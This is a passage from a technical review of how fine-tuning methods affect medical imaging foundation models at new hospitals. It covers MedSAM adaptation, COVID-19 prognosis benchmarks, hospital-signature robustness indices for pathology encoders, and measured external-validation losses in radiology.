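Full fine-tuning trained more than 20 times as many weights as any other method and lost the least performance on ultrasound and mammograms. Standard LoRA lost almost ten times as much as full fine-tuning. The five lightweight methods all trained about the same number of weights, but their losses ranged from 0.043 to 0.176, so the number of trained weights explains very little of the loss here.

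On the second skin collection, though, standard LoRA was the best method. That collection is the study's closest equivalent to another hospital, since it has the same kind of image and the same target but comes from a different source. Going from skin photographs to mammograms is a much larger change than most hospitals will ever need a model to handle, and the mammogram test mainly measures whether MedSAM keeps an ability it had before fine-tuning. On these results, a dermatology clinic could reasonably choose standard LoRA, but a hospital that wanted one model for every department should avoid it.

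The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the number of weights trained, because the learning rates differed. Full fine-tuning used a rate of 0.00001 and the other methods used 0.0001, so each of its steps was smaller. It took about four times as many steps because it processed one image at a time instead of four, but it may still have changed the model less overall. Developers often use a lower rate for full fine-tuning, so the result is relevant to practice, but the method might have lost its lead at a higher rate.

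The results of fully fine-tuning MedSAM don't necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues' theory either. Their theorem concerns a head that starts with random weights, but MedSAM's decoder could already draw outlines before the researchers trained it on skin images. Starting with this decoder is like starting the head near 2 in the two-input example.

### Changes in the decoder

To look for an explanation inside the model, Haralovic and colleagues gave the same images and boxes to each adapted version and to the untuned MedSAM, then compared the two models' internal activity layer by layer. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two networks' representations show the same pattern of similarities and differences among the images. A fall in CKA means that a layer's representations have changed from those in the untuned model.

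On ultrasound and mammograms, the versions whose decoders drifted less tended to keep more performance. The rank correlation between CKA and the change in Dice was 0.73 for the decoder and only 0.09 for the encoder. On the two skin collections, the decoder correlation was close to zero. The researchers included encoder-only LoRA because of this pattern. They expected a method that leaves the decoder's weights unchanged to transfer better, and it did lose far less performance than standard LoRA.

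They warn, however, that their 3,000 observations are not independent, because the same images and the same underlying model recur across methods, runs and boxes. They therefore advise readers to treat the p-values as descriptive. Six methods, three kinds of training box and three runs give only 54 adapted models, and models that share a method are likely to be similar. The correlation might largely reflect the difference between the three methods that did badly and the other three.

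Retraining the decoder can't be enough to cause the large losses, because decoder-only fine-tuning changed nothing else and lost only 0.052. Encoder-only LoRA lost 0.043, and the difference between the two is within the variation between runs. The three methods that lost most all trained parameters in the decoder and also changed what the encoder passed to it, so the combination may be the problem. But full fine-tuning also did both and lost least, perhaps because of its lower learning rate.

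The accuracy of the boxes had a more consistent effect. The researchers trained some versions with accurate boxes and others with boxes that were off by a random 0 to 100 pixels. The inaccurate boxes improved all six methods on held-out skin photographs, where the test boxes were often inaccurate too, but made all six worse on ultrasound and mammograms. Standard LoRA's loss on those images grew from 0.142 to 0.228. A developer who tested only on skin photographs would have chosen the inaccurate boxes for all six methods.

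### A frozen encoder is not enough

An earlier study shows that a model can lose performance outside its training data even if its pretrained weights don't change. In *Do Vision Foundation Models Enhance Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation?*, Cekmeceli, Himmetoglu and colleagues (2024) froze the encoders of four foundation models and trained a decoder for each to outline parts of the brain, prostate and spine. They compared training the decoder alone with three methods that add further trainable parts. One of these, ladder tuning, runs a second, trainable network beside the frozen encoder and combines the features of both.

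| Foundation model | Decoder alone, same source | Ladder tuning, same source | Decoder alone, new source | Ladder tuning, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 41.8 | 33.5 |
| SAM | 83.0 | 84.5 | 38.0 | 32.7 |
| MedSAM | 85.6 | 87.1 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 36.1 |

The figures are Dice scores out of 100. Of the four methods, ladder tuning scored highest on the original source for every model, but lowest on new sources for every model except MedSAM. The second network could learn whatever was peculiar to the training images, and the decoder could then depend on it. Kumar and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because the pretrained features were intact.

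In some tests, models trained on one type of MRI were tested on another, and the spine tests switched between CT and MRI. These large changes explain why even the best scores roughly halved. With smaller changes of scanner, the differences between methods might have been less clear.

### COVID-19 patients at held-out hospitals

Predicting a patient's outcome is harder than outlining a lesion, and the training sets are usually smaller. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (Ruffini et al., 2025) adapted eight foundation models and three conventional networks pretrained on ImageNet to predict the course of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using four datasets and six prediction tasks. Only two of the tasks test performance at new hospitals. They use 1,585 patients from six Italian hospitals and leave each hospital out of training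 in turn. The other four tasks use cross-validation within a single centre.

The first Italian task was to tell severe cases from mild ones, and about half the patients were severe. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure agreement between predicted and actual classes. Here 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect prediction. DINOv2, a general image model, comes in several sizes, so it shows how the size of a model affects the choice of method:

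| Version of DINOv2 | Weights | Linear probing | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 34.2 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Base | 86 million | 35.0 | 34.7 | 35.9 |
| Large | 300 million | 35.0 | 36.6 | 18.5 |

Linear probing scored nearly the same for every model size. Full fine-tuning was the best method for the small version and by far the worst for the large one. Across all eight foundation models, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on four and lost on four. Its scores ranged from 18 to 50, while those of linear probing ranged from 27 to 39. Full fine-tuning was riskier at a new hospital, but its average score was at most a point or two worse.

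Ruffini and colleagues suggest that the large models had too many weights for so few patients. That is plausible, but the learning rate could also be a cause. They used the same starting rate, 0.001, for every model and method, and a rate that suits a small network can make a large one perform much worse. The scores also varied a lot between the held-out hospitals. The small version's scores had a standard deviation of 13.8 after full fine-tuning, so its 15-point lead over linear probing is uncertain.

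The second Italian task used the same X-rays to predict death, which occurred in only 16% of patients. Most lightweight methods did much worse on it, but some of these results look like failed training. Eight of the eleven models had exactly the same score, 12.8 with a standard deviation of 3.8, when only the constants added in each layer were trained. Four of the foundation models had that same result after full fine-tuning. Such different networks would be very unlikely to score identically unless they had stopped distinguishing between patients. Two of the conventional networks reached about 46 and 52 after full fine-tuning, but with standard deviations of 25 and 31.

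The researchers also trained the foundation models on only 2 to 32 patients per class. Linear probing was the most stable method overall, although no method did well. They left full fine-tuning out of this test because they expected it to overfit.

Ruffini and colleagues conclude that no single strategy is best everywhere. Their tests can rank methods at new hospitals but can't measure how much performance each method lost there, because there is no internal score for the Italian patients to compare with.

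### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

A hospital may face a more basic choice between fine-tuning a foundation model and training a network from scratch. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues compared the two for outlining organs and tumours on three-dimensional scans. In seven settings, they trained models on data from one source and tested them on data from another, where the organ or tumour was defined in the same way. The test data included heart scans from a held-out centre and brain tumour scans from another country. They used a short training schedule to limit overfitting to the training source.

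Their fine-tuned convolutional model had an average Dice score of 84.4 in-distribution and 74.9 out-of-distribution. The same kind of network trained from scratch scored 70.4 out-of-distribution, so pretraining added 4.5 points. Pretraining hardly changed the relative drop, since the fine-tuned model kept 88.8% of its in-distribution score and the network trained from scratch kept 87.4%. These figures imply that the network trained from scratch scored about 80.5 in-distribution, so the fine-tuned model already led by about 3.9 points there. The foundation model CURIA kept 87.5%, slightly more than the network trained from scratch, but scored only 62.7 out-of-distribution, so a smaller relative drop again did not mean a better model.

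These tests do not show whether a frozen encoder would have done better still, because the researchers trained the whole network for every model in the seven settings. They transferred only the encoder's weights and started the decoder from random values, conditions under which Kumar and colleagues expect distortion.

Academic and industrial partners ran their own experiments on the study's 29 external-validation datasets. Pretrained models generally did better than models trained from scratch, especially where the partners had few training cases. Each partner fine-tuned the model on its own data, so "external" has a different meaning here than in most of the medical literature. The result is good evidence that a foundation model helps a hospital build a local model, but no evidence that a model fine-tuned at hospital A will work at hospital B.

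Pretraining did not help on every task. At classifying whole scans, the pretrained convolutional model did worse after fine-tuning than the same network trained from scratch. The researchers blame its pretraining task, filling in missing parts of scans. That task rewards attention to local detail, while a diagnosis may depend on the whole image.

### When to fine-tune

Most of the individual studies are small or have settings that favour one method. A broader review by Phuntsho and colleagues found 473 medical imaging studies that compared adapted versions of the same pretrained model, either general or medical. The studies gave no consistent ranking of frozen encoders, LoRA-like methods, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning, and performance did not rise or fall steadily with the number of weights changed. The same procedure can also affect two models differently. In one comparison that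 the review describes, retraining the last two blocks of MedSigLIP left its accuracy almost unchanged (94.8%, against 94.4% when frozen), but doing the same to RETFound, a model for images of the retina, reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%.

Fine-tuning is most likely to help when the pretrained features lack something that the task needs. A linear probe that does badly even at hospital A is a sign of this, since no head can recover information that the features don't contain. Fine-tuning also helps when hospital B is much like A, because little of B's data then falls outside the range of the training data, where distortion would affect it. The skin collections and CIFAR-10.1 are both examples.

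The risk of losing performance is greatest when the pretrained features are already good, the training cases are few or all alike, and the new data are very different. If a linear probe almost matches the fine-tuned model at A, fine-tuning adds little there and may still reduce performance at B. Starting with a random head increases the risk. Training the head by linear probing before fine-tuning the whole model takes little extra computing and did better than plain fine-tuning on all ten of Kumar and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests. It is therefore a sensible default, although none of the medical comparisons above tested it.

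The purpose of the training matters as well as its extent. For example, developers can fine-tune a model to ignore differences between scanners, in which case they intend to change its features.

A developer with data from a second hospital can use it to compare a linear probe, a probe followed by fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning, then confirm the choice at a third hospital. Few researchers have done anything like this, and only 138 of the 473 comparisons included a qualifying external test. Calibration is even less well studied. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in just 10 of the 705 studies in their full review, so hardly anyone has checked whether fine-tuning makes predicted risks less accurate at a new hospital.

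## Hospital signatures in pathology models

The argument about feature distortion holds only if the pretrained features are worth preserving. In pathology, where doctors diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, those features also contain a lot of information about which hospital prepared the slide. A classifier built on them can fail at a new hospital even if its developers never change the encoder.

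### How a hospital marks its slides

A laboratory cuts a biopsy into thin sections, dyes them and scans them. Laboratories do each step a little differently, and the differences are often visible. In Camelyon, the collection of lymph-node slides used to make the Camelyon17 split, tiles from Utrecht are much more purple than tiles from Nijmegen.

Developers pretrain most pathology encoders on millions of tiles without diagnoses. One common method trains the encoder to give similar features to two crops of the same picture. The crops share a dye and scanner as well as tissue, so the encoder can match them using features that describe the dye as well as the cells. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports 88% to 98% accuracy in identifying a slide's hospital from the features of current encoders.

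A hospital signature does little harm if hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in the data used to train the classifier. But if one hospital supplies mostly cancerous tissue and another mostly healthy tissue, a linear probe can reduce its training error by giving weight to the features that describe the dye, even though the encoder is frozen. In an example from BIFOLD, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. At a third hospital, such a classifier's errors would depend partly on which training hospital's slides the new slides resembled.

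### Counting neighbours

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen proposed the robustness index, which compares the influence of biology and hospital on an encoder's features. For each tile, they found its 50 nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar features. They counted how many neighbours had the same biological class (in their test, the same type of cancer) and how many came from the same medical centre. They then added up both counts over all tiles and divided one by the other:

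original index = same-class neighbours / same-centre neighbours

A value above 1 means that a tile's neighbours share its class more often than its centre. The ratio has no upper limit.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB with a different version of the index. A neighbour with the same class and the same centre could be close for either reason, so PathoROB ignores it. It also ignores neighbours that share neither. The index uses only the other two kinds:

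PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre, both summed over all tiles. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

As an invented example, take a tumour tile from Utrecht with ten neighbours:

| Neighbours | Number | Same class | Same centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, Utrecht | 4 | Yes | Yes |
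| Tumour, Nijmegen | 2 | Yes | No |
| Normal, Utrecht | 3 | No | Yes |
| Normal, Nijmegen | 1 | No | No |

Six neighbours share the tile's class and seven share its centre, so the original index is 6/7, or 0.86. The PathoROB index is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. If the tile had 40 tumour neighbours from Utrecht instead of 4, the original index would rise to 42/43, or 0.98, while the PathoROB index would stay at 0.40. The two scales are easy to confuse, but on the original scale a score of 0.9 means that the centre slightly dominates, while on PathoROB's it means that biology strongly dominates.

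A PathoROB score also depends on how many classes and centres the dataset has. An encoder with random features would score about 0.5 on Camelyon, which has two classes and two centres, and about 0.29 on Tolkach-ESCA, a set of oesophageal tissue with six classes and three centres. The score is lower on Tolkach-ESCA because each tile has two and a half times as many potential OS neighbours as SO neighbours. An average over several datasets therefore mixes slightly different scales.

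### Ten encoders, then twenty

De Jong and colleagues tested ten frozen public encoders on 2,000 tiles from the public slide archive TCGA. The tiles covered five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon 0.84. Phikon-v2 scored only 0.74, although it was pretrained on far more tiles than Phikon.

A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer type for 83.0%. This comparison somewhat understates how well the encoder captures cancer type, because a random tile may not show enough tissue to reveal the type, while every tile shows the dye.

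The errors are better evidence that the hospital signature affects diagnosis. The researchers classified each tile by a vote of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. They limited this analysis to the two cancer types with tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder, and above 95% for Phikon-v2's closest neighbours. Training a logistic regression classifier did not fully solve the problem, since it was more likely to misclassify the tiles that neighbour voting had misclassified because of their centre.

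PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 frozen encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and Kömen and colleagues found deficits in every encoder. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) gives the range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and reports a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of pretraining data. According to BIFOLD, the best encoders were large ones pretrained on diverse data and those trained on images paired with text.

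Kömen and colleagues also tried two remedies that leave the encoder unchanged. Stain normalization recolours the tiles to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the features to remove differences between centres. Both considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital signature, but even together they did not eliminate that risk.

### Tiles that the index leaves out

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* points out a flaw in how PathoROB counts neighbours. PathoROB uses a number of neighbours that works well for predicting the biological class, which is 11 on Camelyon. Of those neighbours, 86% to 93% share both the tile's class and its centre, so they don't count. Depending on the encoder, 54% to 90% of Camelyon tiles have no neighbour that counts and drop out of the index. Two encoders' scores can therefore describe different sets of tiles.

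The paper proposes a measure called CRoMa (Cross-confounder Robustness Margin), which uses distances instead of counts. For each tile, it finds the five nearest SO tiles and the five nearest OS tiles, however far away they are, and averages the distance to each group:

margin = (OS distance − SO distance) / (OS distance + SO distance)

If the OS tiles are at an average distance of 0.3 and the SO tiles at 0.2, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.2. A positive margin means that biology affects the tile's distances more than the hospital does. Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon is 0.20, so for a typical tile, the OS group is about 1.5 times as far away as the SO group.

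The same encoder can look quite different on the two measures. UNI has a PathoROB index of only 0.11 on Camelyon, which looks like a nearly complete failure, but fewer than 10% of tiles contribute to that index. UNI's median margin over all tiles is −0.03, so class and centre are almost balanced for the typical tile.

The flaw matters much less for ranking encoders. CRoMa and the PathoROB index rank the 20 encoders in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets. On Camelyon, both rankings are also close to one based on how badly a simple classifier identifies the centre. CRoMa's main advantage is that it gives every tile its own score. All 20 encoders have some tiles for which the hospital outweighs the biology. On Camelyon, the share of such tiles ranges from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

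### Accuracy at an unseen hospital

The index is of little use to a hospital choosing an encoder unless it predicts how well a classifier will work on that hospital's own slides. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment that PathoROB introduced and the CRoMa paper repeated. The researchers trained linear probes on frozen features, using a series of training sets with the same number of tiles but an increasingly strong link between class and hospital. In the first set the two were unrelated, and in the last the hospital completely determined the class. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost on average, both at hospitals from the training data and at unseen ones.

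The table gives the rank correlation between each robustness measure and how well the encoder's accuracy held up.

| Measure and test hospitals | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach-ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index, hospitals in training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| PathoROB index, unseen hospitals | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CRoMa, hospitals in training | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CRoMa, unseen hospitals | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

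Encoders with a higher index were clearly less prone to this shortcut. The relation was weaker at unseen hospitals, where new slides can cause errors unrelated to the shortcut, and CRoMa predicted the loss of performance there no better than the index did. The Camelyon correlation of 0.65 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.85, because it is based on only 20 encoders, several of which are closely related.

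This experiment measures how much accuracy an encoder loses, not how accurate it is at the unseen hospital. An encoder can be more robust than others but less accurate. DINOv2-B, a general model pretrained on ordinary photographs, has a robustness index of 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. But when the researchers predicted tumours by neighbour voting, its balanced accuracy was 91.9%, lower than that of all 20. Its features contain relatively little information about the hospital, but also less about the disease.

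PANDA-PLUS-Bench seems to show that the index doesn't predict accuracy at all. Ebbert and Della Corte used frozen encoders to sort small patches of nine prostate slides from nine patients into benign tissue and three growth patterns of cancer. They tested each encoder with training and test patches from the same slide, and again with one slide left out of training.

| Encoder | Original index | Accuracy, same slide | Accuracy, left-out slide |
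|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 71.8% | 47.2% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 71.5% | 50.8% |
| UNI2 | 0.93 | 71.5% | 47.6% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 76.7% | 51.9% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 72.2% | 47.2% |
| HistoEncoder | not available | 79.6% | 59.7% |

Virchow2 has by far the highest index but ties for the lowest accuracy on left-out slides. Across the six encoders with an index, the rank correlation between the index and this accuracy is about −0.06.

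This is weak evidence against the index, though. All nine slides came from one hospital, so the benchmark tests transfer between patients, while the index concerns differences between centres. The six encoders also performed too poorly to compare, because always guessing the most common growth pattern, which makes up 46% of a slide's patches on average, would have been nearly as accurate as most of them. With only nine slides, chance could easily explain differences of a few points.

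In Ebbert and Della Corte's tests, HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had the best accuracy on left-out slides even though its features identified the slide more reliably than any other encoder's (90% of the time). These results don't support their conclusion that encoding less of the confounding information is necessary, though not sufficient, for good performance. Part of HistoEncoder's lead may come from the larger patches it received, which show more of the surrounding tissue.

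A larger study suggests the opposite. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used eight frozen encoders to classify 621 slides of skin tumours from Valencia and Granada. They scored how strongly each encoder's features clustered by hospital, and this score agrees closely with the original robustness index. Encoders with less clustering tended to be more accurate, and the clustering explained 35% of the variation in accuracy with one type of classifier and 43% with another.

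But both hospitals contributed slides to training and testing, so this is not a test at an unseen hospital either. One encoder, PLIP, may also account for much of the relation. It had the strongest clustering, and with the better classifier its accuracy was more than ten points below the next-worst encoder's.

On this evidence, the index is useful for ruling out encoders that are likely to pick up a hospital shortcut, especially when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. It is not a good substitute for testing the finished classifier on local slides.

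### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner differences

Fine-tuning can also remove some of the hospital signature from the encoder itself. Developers train the encoder to give similar features to the same tissue however a laboratory has stained and scanned it. Unlike fine-tuning on one hospital's diagnoses, this training uses no diagnoses. Developers can then freeze the encoder again and train a separate classifier on its features for each task.

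In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten encoders improved. For example, before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's features for Camelyon tiles partly matched the medical centres (an agreement of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and matched tumour status no better than chance (0.00). Afterwards, the agreement was 0.01 for centres and 0.67 for tumour status. None of the five Camelyon centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the effect carried over to new hospitals.

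The paper also reports a 43% improvement on other benchmarks, a figure based on the encoders' ranks. The scores themselves rose much less. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. These gains are still notable because removing the signature could also have removed useful information.

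*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) objects that Filiot and colleagues had not disclosed their training data or method as of September, and describes its own method, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA uses PLISM, a public dataset in which researchers stained sections of 46 types of human tissue in 13 ways and scanned them on seven scanners. The resulting 91 versions of the same tissue are aligned so that each tile has a counterpart in every other version.

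In each step, SPECTRA takes a tile from one version and 900 candidate tiles from another. One candidate shows the same spot in the tissue, and the encoder has to give it more similar features than the other 899. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so information about either cannot help to find the match. In its basic form, the loss for one tile is

loss = −ln( e^(s₁ / 0.07) / sum of e^(s / 0.07) over all candidates )

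Here s is the similarity between the tile's features and a candidate's, and s₁ is the similarity for the correct candidate. If there are only two candidates, and the correct one has a similarity of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.7, the fraction is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the two were equally similar, the loss would be 0.69. This kind of training is called contrastive learning, and it pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. SPECTRA applies it through LoRA, so it trains under 5% as many weights as the encoder has.

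The two methods reached similar scores on the five encoders that both papers tested:

| Encoder | Index before | After Filiot and colleagues' method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The index rose for all seven encoders in the SPECTRA paper, by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the index to choose which saved version of each encoder to keep. They did not use the other benchmarks for that choice. The average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks also rose for every encoder, by between 0.009 and 0.038.

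SPECTRA also made some results worse. On TCGA tiles, it lowered class purity, the share of a tile's nearest neighbours that belong to its class, by 0.010 to 0.030 for every encoder. The loss was larger on another set of TCGA tiles, where the researchers tested seven encoders with three kinds of classifier. The score fell in 20 of the 21 combinations, by an average of 5 points.

Fine-tuning may have lowered the scores by removing some useful biological information, or by removing a shortcut that had inflated the original scores. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them. In TCGA, each tissue source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so features that identify the source also help to identify the cancer. If the loss came from removing this shortcut, the lower score is the more accurate one.

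Calibration also worsened on average for four of the seven encoders, which the index would not detect. The SPECTRA paper cites a study in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices and found that calibration shifted even where AUC barely changed.

Other ways of training may work too. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used a method related to LoRA with strong random alterations of the images, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

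It is less certain that these gains carry over to diagnosis at a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how robust a task-specific model is to distribution shift. The correlations in the CRoMa paper come mostly from encoders whose developers were not trying to raise the index, and could weaken once developers train for robustness and select versions by their score. To test this directly, researchers could use slides from one group of hospitals to train two classifiers of the same design, one on features from the original encoder and one on features from the fine-tuned encoder, then compare their accuracy and calibration at another group of hospitals.

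## Measured losses in medical imaging

Many radiology studies have directly measured how much accuracy a finished classifier loses at a new hospital, which a robustness index does not show. Two reviews published in 2022 collected the early results.

### Two reviews of early deep learning

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched for studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 in which a neural network made a diagnosis from images and the researchers tested it on outside data. They found 83 studies of 86 algorithms, and 70 of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the outside data. The percentages that Ridley gives in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* correspond to these counts:

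| Change on outside data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Less than 0.05 either way | 40 |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Ridley describes these as differences in AUC, although the studies did not all use the same measure. The outside datasets were usually smaller than the ones used for development, so individual results are noisy. But noise alone would have produced about as many large gains as large losses, and 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 while only four gained that much. Yu and colleagues also distrust the gains. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their explanation for the largest gain, that the outside dataset, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, contained very straightforward examples.

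The other review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (RAISE; Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), covers 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, including networks that outline organs or tumours as well as those that make diagnoses. In the 77 studies where internal and external performance could be compared, external performance was 6% lower on average, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Kelly, Judge and colleagues don't say whether these are relative losses or percentage points, but the difference is small for a typical result. An AUC of 0.90, the median in the review, would fall by 0.05 if the loss is relative and by 0.06 if it is in percentage points. This is close to the median loss in Yu and colleagues' review, just under 0.05.

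Neither review separates fine-tuned models from models trained from scratch. Kelly and colleagues counted 247 studies that used transfer learning, which usually means starting from a pretrained network, but they did not compare the performance losses in those studies with the losses in the rest. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger or smaller loss and found none. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it made a significant difference.

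Both reviews probably understate the typical loss, because researchers may be less likely to publish a model that failed its outside test. The reviews also predate large foundation models, so they provide little evidence about them.

### Four chest X-ray collections tested on each other

The reviews pool different tasks, diseases and measures, but Rafferty and Rajan kept these the same. They trained seven convolutional networks on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every network on all four, using six labels. They do not mention pretrained weights when describing the training, so the results are not evidence about fine-tuning.

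They reported AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, alongside AUC. Precision is also called positive predictive value, and recall is also called sensitivity. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the model finds more of the ill patients. A model that guesses has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which averages about 0.17 over the six labels.

Each cell below gives the median AUC of the seven networks, followed by their median AUPRC.

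| Trained on | Stanford (CheXpert) | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | NIH (ChestX-ray14) | Spain (PadChest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.51 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.25 |
| NIH | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.69 |
| Spain | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.94 / 0.82 |

Half of the 12 outside AUCs are below 0.60. The NIH and Spanish networks worked fairly well on each other's X-rays, but no outside network worked well at Stanford.

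The Spanish networks lost more AUPRC than AUC at Stanford and Boston. Rafferty and Rajan write that the losses were more than 0.5 in AUPRC and about 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC. The scores in their table give losses of 0.53 to 0.65 in AUPRC and 0.26 to 0.46 in AUC, so some of the AUC losses were larger than the text states.

The drops in AUC and AUPRC differ partly because the two measures have different ranges. AUC can fall by at most 0.5 before it reaches chance level, while AUPRC here can fall by 0.83. Between Spain and Boston, the median network lost 91% of its above-chance AUC and 97% of its above-chance AUPRC, so the relative losses were similar and performance was close to chance on both measures.

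AUPRC is also more sensitive than AUC to mistakes at the top of the ranking. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a model ranks all of them first, so its AUC and AUPRC are both 1. At another hospital, the model also puts 50 healthy patients with chest tubes above everyone else. Each ill patient ranks above 850 of the 900 healthy ones, so the AUC is 0.94. But a doctor going down the list would see 50 false alarms before the first ill patient, and the AUPRC is 0.45. This probably explains some of the loss between Spain and the NIH, where the median network lost 30% of its AUC above guessing but 40% of its AUPRC above guessing.

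### Label differences or image differences

Rafferty and Rajan checked the labels, but did not measure how much of the loss came from labels and how much from images. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 X-rays from Boston and 120 from Stanford, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumonia, agreement was between 15% and 45%. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, which it often misread. It labelled one patient as having pneumonia based on a report that said there was nothing to suggest pneumonia. When a radiologist disputed a label, the original report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases from Boston and 64 of 70 from Stanford.

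Labels this poor make every score in the table hard to interpret, but they probably don't explain the worst losses. The same software labelled the Boston and Stanford collections, yet the Boston networks scored close to chance at Stanford. The networks transferred much better between the NIH and Spanish collections, which differed in both labelling method and language.

The images differ between collections. Rafferty and Rajan trained another network from scratch to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. This shows that the differences are easy to learn, but not that the diagnostic networks relied on them.

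The losses may also not be a stable property of the four collections. Two similar networks trained at Stanford had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.54 on the Spanish X-rays, and the first scored higher there than at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the choice of network, but this gap suggests that the details of training matter too. They used a single random seed for all the training, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

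### Fine-tuned models on the same X-rays

In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) got a very different result using three of the same collections. They fully fine-tuned two mid-sized networks, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which others had pretrained on ordinary photographs, on the Boston X-rays. They then tested them on the NIH and Stanford X-rays, using seven labels that all three collections share.

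| Network and pretraining | AUC at NIH | Loss | AUC at Stanford | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.767 | 0.009 | 0.797 | 0.023 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 0.773 | 0.014 | 0.801 | 0.027 |
| ViT-B, DINOv3 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 0.806 | 0.023 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 0.770 | 0.015 | 0.798 | 0.027 |
| ConvNeXt-B, DINOv3 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 0.807 | 0.026 |

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a ConvNeXt-B on Boston X-rays, and its AUC at Stanford was 0.58. The fine-tuned networks' higher AUCs may not be due to pretraining, because those networks also had slightly different labels and about five times as many training images, including X-rays taken from front to back as well as from back to front. The comparison does show that neither the labels nor the images at Stanford prevent a network trained in Boston from working there.

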